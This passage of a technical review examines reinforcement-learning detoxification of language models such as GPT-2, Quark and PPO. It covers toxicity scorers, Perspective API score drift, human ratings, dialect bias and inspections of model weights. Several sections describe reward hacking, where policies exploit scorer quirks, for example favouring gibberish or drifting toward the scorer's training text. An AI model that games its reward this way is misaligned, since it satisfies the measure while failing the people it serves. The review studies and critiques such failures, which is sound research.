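| dist-2 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| dist-3 | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Share of repeated four-token runs | 0.0037 ± 0.0013 | 0.0046 ± 0.0010 |

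The RINSE text was more varied, by about two standard errors on both dist-2 and dist-3. The perplexity gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The comparison also depends on the scorer. If the two models were matched for toxicity using the Danish classifier, they may not have been equally toxic to an English reader, and one may have stayed fluent because it changed less.

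At each PPO round, *Dr. Post-Training* estimates the change in the weights that would most increase the expected reward, then drops samples whose gradients point in the opposite direction. One version applies this test once to the whole network, and another applies it separately to each layer. Both discard samples more often than the earlier filter, IIF, which selects only once per round.

| Method | Time to reach the reward of standard PPO at step 80 | Final toxicity |
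|---|---|---|
| IIF | 2 to 3 times sooner | Between standard PPO and the methods below |
| One decision for the whole network | 3 to 4 times sooner | About a tenth of standard PPO's |
| A decision for each layer | About 5 times sooner | About a tenth of standard PPO's |

These results hold when the program filters samples by their effect on expected reward. When it filters them by their effect on PPO's training loss, the methods differ early in training but end at about the same level. With either filter, the methods' early ranking by reward matches their ranking by the separate toxicity score.

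The paper also reports that the gains held under three other toxicity judges. This is more convincing than the Danish classifier's result alone, because several judges are less likely to all be affected by the same incidental feature of the text. But even if the judges agree on which method is better, that does not establish how much better it is. A tenfold fall in one classifier's score could be a much smaller change in another's.

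### Combining scorers in one reward

A program can use a second scorer in the reward instead of keeping it for testing. If the two scorers' errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, averaging the scores reduces the exaggeration in the training score to (1 + ρ)/2 of its former size, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of it. As with a test classifier, the benefit is greater when the errors differ more.

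How the scores are combined also matters. Suppose scorer A gives a non-toxicity score of 0.60 to a harmless sentence about a minority and 0.99 to gibberish. Scorer B gives them 0.90 and 0.70, and both scorers give an ordinary sentence 0.90. The table shows the factor by which optimal training at β = 0.1 multiplies each text's odds relative to the ordinary sentence.

| Reward | Sentence about a minority | Gibberish |
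|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.05 | 2.46 |
| Scorer B | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Lower of the two | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Training with scorer A alone makes gibberish more common. Rewarding the policy with the lower of the two scores prevents this, because gibberish then earns a high reward only if both scorers rate it highly. However, a false alarm from either scorer is enough to suppress a harmless sentence, so this rule combines the biases of both. Averaging the scores weakens each scorer's errors without removing them.

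Using both scorers in the reward also leaves neither available as an independent test of the result. A researcher with two scorers has to choose between a more robust reward and a better test, or find a third scorer.

### Perspective API scores from different years

Perspective's scores can change whenever Jigsaw updates the model on its servers. Pozzobon and colleagues showed this by rescoring UDDIA's unchanged outputs. Two other pairs of published figures suggest a shift of similar size. The table lists expected maximum toxicity.

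| What Perspective scored | Earlier figure | Later figure | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs of UDDIA | 0.332 | 0.236 | 0.71 |
| Quark's published model | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.76 |
| Unmodified GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.385 | 0.73 |

Only the UDDIA row isolates the change in the scorer. The other two rows compare results from different papers, which may have used new samples or different prompts. Still, all three ratios are similar, and a scorer that had become about a quarter more lenient would explain them.

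The change has an even larger effect on toxicity probability, because it moves many scores across the threshold of 0.5. For GPT-2 large, the published probability fell from 0.520 to 0.254. If all 25 continuations for each prompt were independent and equally likely to be toxic, this would correspond to a drop in the share of toxic continuations from 2.9% to 1.2% without any training.

The mixed table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* shows how this distorts comparisons. It puts the 2022 figures for PPO (0.218) and Quark (0.196) beside the newer GPT-2 baseline. PPO and Quark then appear to reduce toxicity by 43% and 49%, although the reductions in the original experiment, with a baseline of 0.527, were 59% and 63%. PPLM appears to increase toxicity by 35%.

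The mixture also favours the paper's own method, which scores 0.152 against Quark's 0.196. Quark's rescored figure is 0.148, so the newer method's apparent lead of more than a fifth has no support. This does not show that Quark is better, because the two experiments may differ in other ways.

The second toxicity column in the same table is mislabelled, which makes the table harder to use. It is headed "average toxicity", but the steering method FUDGE has 0.371 there and a maximum of 0.302, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The column almost certainly lists toxicity probabilities, as the matching values in older papers suggest.

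Rescoring everything with one version of Perspective avoids mixing scales. *DESTEIN* (2024), which steers a model's internal activations without fine-tuning it, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended. Its figures for other methods differ from those in earlier papers, which suggests that it retested them. The percentages below are reductions from each paper's own GPT-2 large baseline.

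| Model | *Learning Tractable Distributions* | *DESTEIN* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 0.557 |
| GeDi | 0.363 (6% lower) | 0.416 (25% lower) |
| DExperts | 0.314 (18% lower) | 0.270 (52% lower) |

GeDi, another method that guides generation with a second model, appears to have almost no effect in one paper and a moderate effect in the other. DExperts removes either a fifth or half of the measured toxicity, depending on the paper. Different settings may explain some of the gap, but comparing outdated scores for these methods with a newly scored baseline would produce the same pattern.

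The *DESTEIN* baseline is higher than the 0.527 from 2022, even though Perspective had become more lenient. The choice of prompts probably explains this. Under the newer scores, about 10,000 prompts previously counted as toxic move into the non-toxic group, which makes that group harder, and the test may also have included toxic prompts. Rescoring therefore makes methods comparable within a paper, but not across papers. The main comparison in *DESTEIN* leaves out PPO and Quark, so it provides no corrected figures for them.

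Perplexity has a similar problem. Quark's published perplexity of 12.47 is slightly higher than GPT-2's 11.31 in the same experiment. But compared with the 25.57 that *Learning Tractable Distributions* reports for GPT-2 large, it would suggest unusually predictable text, a possible sign of collapse.

### After Perspective API

Once Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to use it to score new models or check old results. Researchers can still rescore stored outputs and published models with other classifiers, but results for which only the scores remain can't be compared directly with later work. Scoring the same texts with Perspective and an open classifier before the closure would allow a rough conversion between the two scales.

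No single scorer has replaced Perspective. The February 2026 version of *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* still used it. Liu and colleagues and *Dr. Post-Training* used open hate-speech classifiers, and the risk-conditioned method of Liu, Wu and colleagues added a language model that compared outputs for safety. An open classifier stays unchanged, but hate speech is narrower than toxicity, so training on a hate-speech score may do less to discourage crude abuse of an individual.

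None of these papers reports training the same starting model against several scorers and then having people judge the results. Such an experiment could compare a general toxicity classifier, a hate-speech classifier and a classifier trained with identity labels, using the same prompts and number of updates for each. Because the scorers use different scales, the researchers would have to adjust β for each one until the policies had the same KL divergence from the starting model. They could then score every policy with every classifier. If each policy did best on the classifier used to train it but human raters saw no difference between the policies, the policies would mostly have learned their scorers' peculiarities. If one policy was less toxic to human raters and still wrote normally about religion and minorities, its scorer would be the better choice, regardless of its F1.

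## Human ratings, text audits and inspections of the trained models

Human readers can detect errors that several toxicity classifiers share, and researchers can look inside a model for changes that don't show in its output. Both kinds of evidence show that detoxified models really are less toxic but lose things that a toxicity score does not measure.

### How raters judged Quark

Lu and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used only those who passed a qualification test. They took 100 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and WritingPrompts. Raters saw a continuation by Quark beside one by another model and chose which was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, which followed more naturally from the prompt (topicality), and which was more grammatical and coherent (fluency). Three raters judged each of 1,200 comparisons.

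Each pair of figures in the table shows the share of comparisons that favoured Quark, then the share that favoured the other model. The rest were ties. Quark's expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.196.

| Quark compared with | Other model's expected maximum toxicity | Less toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Less toxic, WritingPrompts | More fluent, RealToxicityPrompts | More fluent, WritingPrompts |
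|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.21 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.23 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.41 / 0.14 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.21 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.32 / 0.20 |

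Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic, more topical and more fluent than every other model on both datasets. This contradicts their own figures, which show that on RealToxicityPrompts Quark tied with both PPO and DAPT on toxicity, and with DExperts on topicality.

The study was also small, with 1,200 comparisons divided among six models and two datasets, or 100 for each pair of figures. Quark's lead over PPO on WritingPrompts is therefore 15 comparisons to 8. If raters had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Quark's lead over unmodified GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts was 21 to 7, and a lead at least as large would occur by chance only about once in 80.

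The tie with PPO is consistent with Quark's slightly better toxicity score. By the earlier estimate, 0.14% of Quark's continuations and 0.18% of PPO's were toxic, and detecting such a small difference would take tens of thousands of comparisons. The tie with DAPT is more surprising, because DAPT's toxicity probability of 0.360 corresponds to about 1.8% toxic continuations, but 100 comparisons would still include only about two of them.

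By the same calculation, unmodified GPT-2 produces about three toxic continuations per 100, too few to explain a gap of 14 comparisons. The raters must have reacted mostly to rudeness that scored below Perspective's threshold of 0.5, or to toxicity that Perspective failed to detect.

*Whispering Experts* (2024) used a harder test for AURA, a detoxification method that intervenes on a model's neurons and does not use reinforcement learning. Half of the prompts were toxic, and five raters judged each pair of continuations. On average across seven models, raters found the AURA version less toxic 35% of the time, the original less toxic 14% of the time, and no difference about half the time.

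Quark's fluency advantage over PPO is more consistent and matches its lower perplexity in earlier comparisons. Raters also slightly preferred Quark's fluency to that of unmodified GPT-2, although Quark's perplexity was higher, so its individual continuations show no obvious damage. But a rater who reads two short texts at a time cannot notice that a model has become repetitive across prompts or has stopped writing about some subject.

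### Reading the published samples

Lu and colleagues print continuations of four toxicity prompts. In all four, Quark keeps to the general subject but replaces something hostile or contentious with something milder. After "The reason why the Muslims were unable to", GPT-2 wrote about an execution and a slaughter, while Quark wrote about founding a city without enough infrastructure. After "At the same time, 37 percent say they", GPT-2 mentioned support for Trump's border wall, and Quark mentioned support for a state Senate candidate. Border policy is contentious but not toxic, so the training may have done more than remove insults. Four samples are too few to show how common this is.

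The same paper's sentiment experiment suggests another kind of drift. The reward came from a classifier trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Lu and colleagues print three continuations from the PPO model trained to avoid negative sentiment, and two turn to film, which their prompts do not mention. One, about Americans and Western Europeans, switches to "My first gripe with this film". The other continues "I know I'm not even" with "half as good an actor".

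The policy had probably moved towards the kind of text its scorer was trained on. A toxicity classifier trained on online comments could similarly make a policy write more like a comment section. Perplexity and distinct n-grams might not reveal this.

### False alarms after detoxification

Random samples from a detoxified model contain little toxic text for people to judge. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, therefore showed raters extra continuations with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for the selection. They collected 300 continuations for each setting and had at least three people rate each one. They tested three ways to detoxify a 1.4-billion-parameter model, none using reinforcement learning: removing high-scoring documents from the training data, using a classifier to choose among up to four sampled continuations,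 and PPLM.

Average human ratings fell along with Perspective scores, so the methods reduced toxicity as readers perceived it. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters called a smaller share toxic as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest treatments, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives, many of which mentioned a minority group. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

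This can happen even if the scorer is as accurate as before. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's texts are toxic, about 81% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only about 7% of the flagged texts are toxic. Reducing the number of flagged texts further would then mostly remove harmless ones.

Raters noticed almost no drop in quality, with the model's ratings for comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt changing by at most 1%, 4% and 1% respectively. But the strictest filtering cut accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. It also increased the model's loss on human-written text. The increase was larger for text about actresses than for text about male actors, and larger for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European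 Americans.

Loss on human-written text can reveal damage that raters of single outputs miss, but a small increase in loss does not rule out bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that accepted text about women only 1% of the time would raise the loss on a 100-token document by at most 0.046 nats per token. For comparison, the strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the documents with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores.

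Human ratings also differed from automatic scores in comparisons between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after tweets in African American English and 0.14 after tweets in White-aligned English. Average human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Raters found no clear difference, so the gap in the automatic scores may have come from Perspective's bias against African American English.

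### Lost quality in African American English

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested how well detoxified models handle language used by or about minority groups. The study applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, none of them reinforcement learning: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. The test texts were non-toxic tweets in African American English, versions of the same messages in White-aligned English, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

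They first measured each model's perplexity on the tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification did more damage. The ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English was about 3 for unmodified GPT-2 and almost 400 for GeDi at its strongest tested setting.

Crowdworkers then compared 30-token continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on topicality, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's text to GPT-2's on topicality half as often for these prompts as for prompts in White-aligned English. Subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap, because the tweets in the two dialects express the same messages.

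### Why reinforcement learning should cause similar damage

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods use. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, so classifiers link the dialect to toxicity, as they do the names of minorities. A method that relies on such a classifier also steers the model away from harmless text.

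Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of classifier to provide its reward. Xu and colleagues took their training data from the Jigsaw comments that Faal and colleagues later used for their reward model. Xu and colleagues also expect the bias to affect models controlled by codes, and Quark's reward tokens are codes of this kind. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit Perspective's biases.

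The size of the effect is harder to predict. A policy gradient acts directly only on text that the policy generates. GPT-2 probably generates little African American English when it continues ordinary web text, so the gradient may not act directly on much of the dialect. A strong KL penalty would also limit the damage, although KL(policy‖reference) increases very little when the policy stops producing a rare dialect.

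The published human ratings of Quark do not separate prompts by dialect or by the group they mention. Faal and colleagues reported results by identity group for their PPO model, but they used toxicity scores and perplexity. A more direct test would be to measure a PPO or Quark model's perplexity on Xu and colleagues' paired tweets before and after training, and to have people rate its continuations.

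### What preference training changes inside GPT-2

A model may stop writing toxic text without losing the ability to write it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this in GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other, using a frozen reference model as the baseline. DPO has the same theoretical optimum as reward training with a KL penalty but needs no separate reward model. Each pair consisted of GPT-2's usual continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and a toxic continuation made with PPLM.

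GPT-2 medium represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers, which its 24 layers update in turn. Part of each layer, called the MLP block, adds

Σ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the current vector and the sum runs over 4,096 units. Each unit has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, which are learned weights. The function σ is large when x points in the key's direction and close to zero when it points the other way. The key thus controls when the unit is active, and the value vector controls which words then become more likely.

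To find the units that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal vectors, which it did with 94% accuracy. They selected the 128 value vectors that aligned most closely with the classifier's "toxic" direction and found that the top ones promoted swear words and insults. They then subtracted one of these vectors from the model's last layer during generation. On 1,199 prompts that readily lead to toxic text, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that the direction contributes to toxic output.

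DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.34. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted GPT-2's internal vectors away from the toxic units' keys, so those units became less active. The toxic value vectors hardly changed. A further intervention confirmed that the suppressed ability remained in the model.

This experiment shows where a change in behaviour came from, which human ratings cannot show. The same shift could also suppress harmless text that activates the toxic units, but the experiment does not measure how much.

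### The same inspection after PPO

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained a model against a classifier's score, although the classifier measured sentiment rather than toxicity. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, a course project at Brown University, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and then used PPO to make its text more positive. The average sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

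The weights again changed very little. Nearly all the changed weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, where 1 means an identical direction. The value vectors that promoted negative words still did so, and Anand and Getzen found that the suppressed ability remained here too.

Unlike in the DPO experiment, some of the ten most negative units became more active after PPO, even though the model as a whole promoted negative words less. Other changes in the network must have outweighed these increases. A drop in the activity of a few selected units is therefore not a reliable sign of what a policy has learned.

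Anand and Getzen attribute the small weight changes to PPO's clipping, but clipping does not limit drift across batches.

They also tried to change ten of the negative vectors by adding a reward for moving them away from their original values, but found no setting that changed the vectors enough and kept the text stable. The reward's design may explain the failure. All the texts in a batch come from the same weights, so they all get the same extra reward, and subtracting a baseline cancels it. A term in the loss would have acted on the vectors directly. The failure is therefore weak evidence that such directions are hard to remove.

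### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spreads them across the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared the weights of ten publicly released models before and after training with PPO, DPO, GRPO and related methods. None of these models was trained against toxicity scores.

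Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. In a separate experiment with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. The penalty had little effect on how many weights changed, but these percentages do not measure the size of the changes.

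The source of the training text mattered much more. Supervised training on a model's own selected answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, compared with about 7% for DPO on text unlike the model's own. Quark trains on its own samples, so it might also change few weights even without a KL penalty. This would fit the small effect of removing Quark's KL term, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not examine Quark.

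They also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. On average, the new models performed at least as well as the fully trained ones, and over 90% of their weights matched those of the fully trained models. Learning these tasks therefore largely did not require changing the other weights.

A model's behaviour can change substantially even when most of its weights count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. Lee and colleagues report a smaller average change than that for their detoxified GPT-2, so most of its weights would count as unchanged, yet its toxicity score fell by more than half. Rounding can also hide small updates, because the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart.

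Weight counts are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, which agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found in their study of forgetting.
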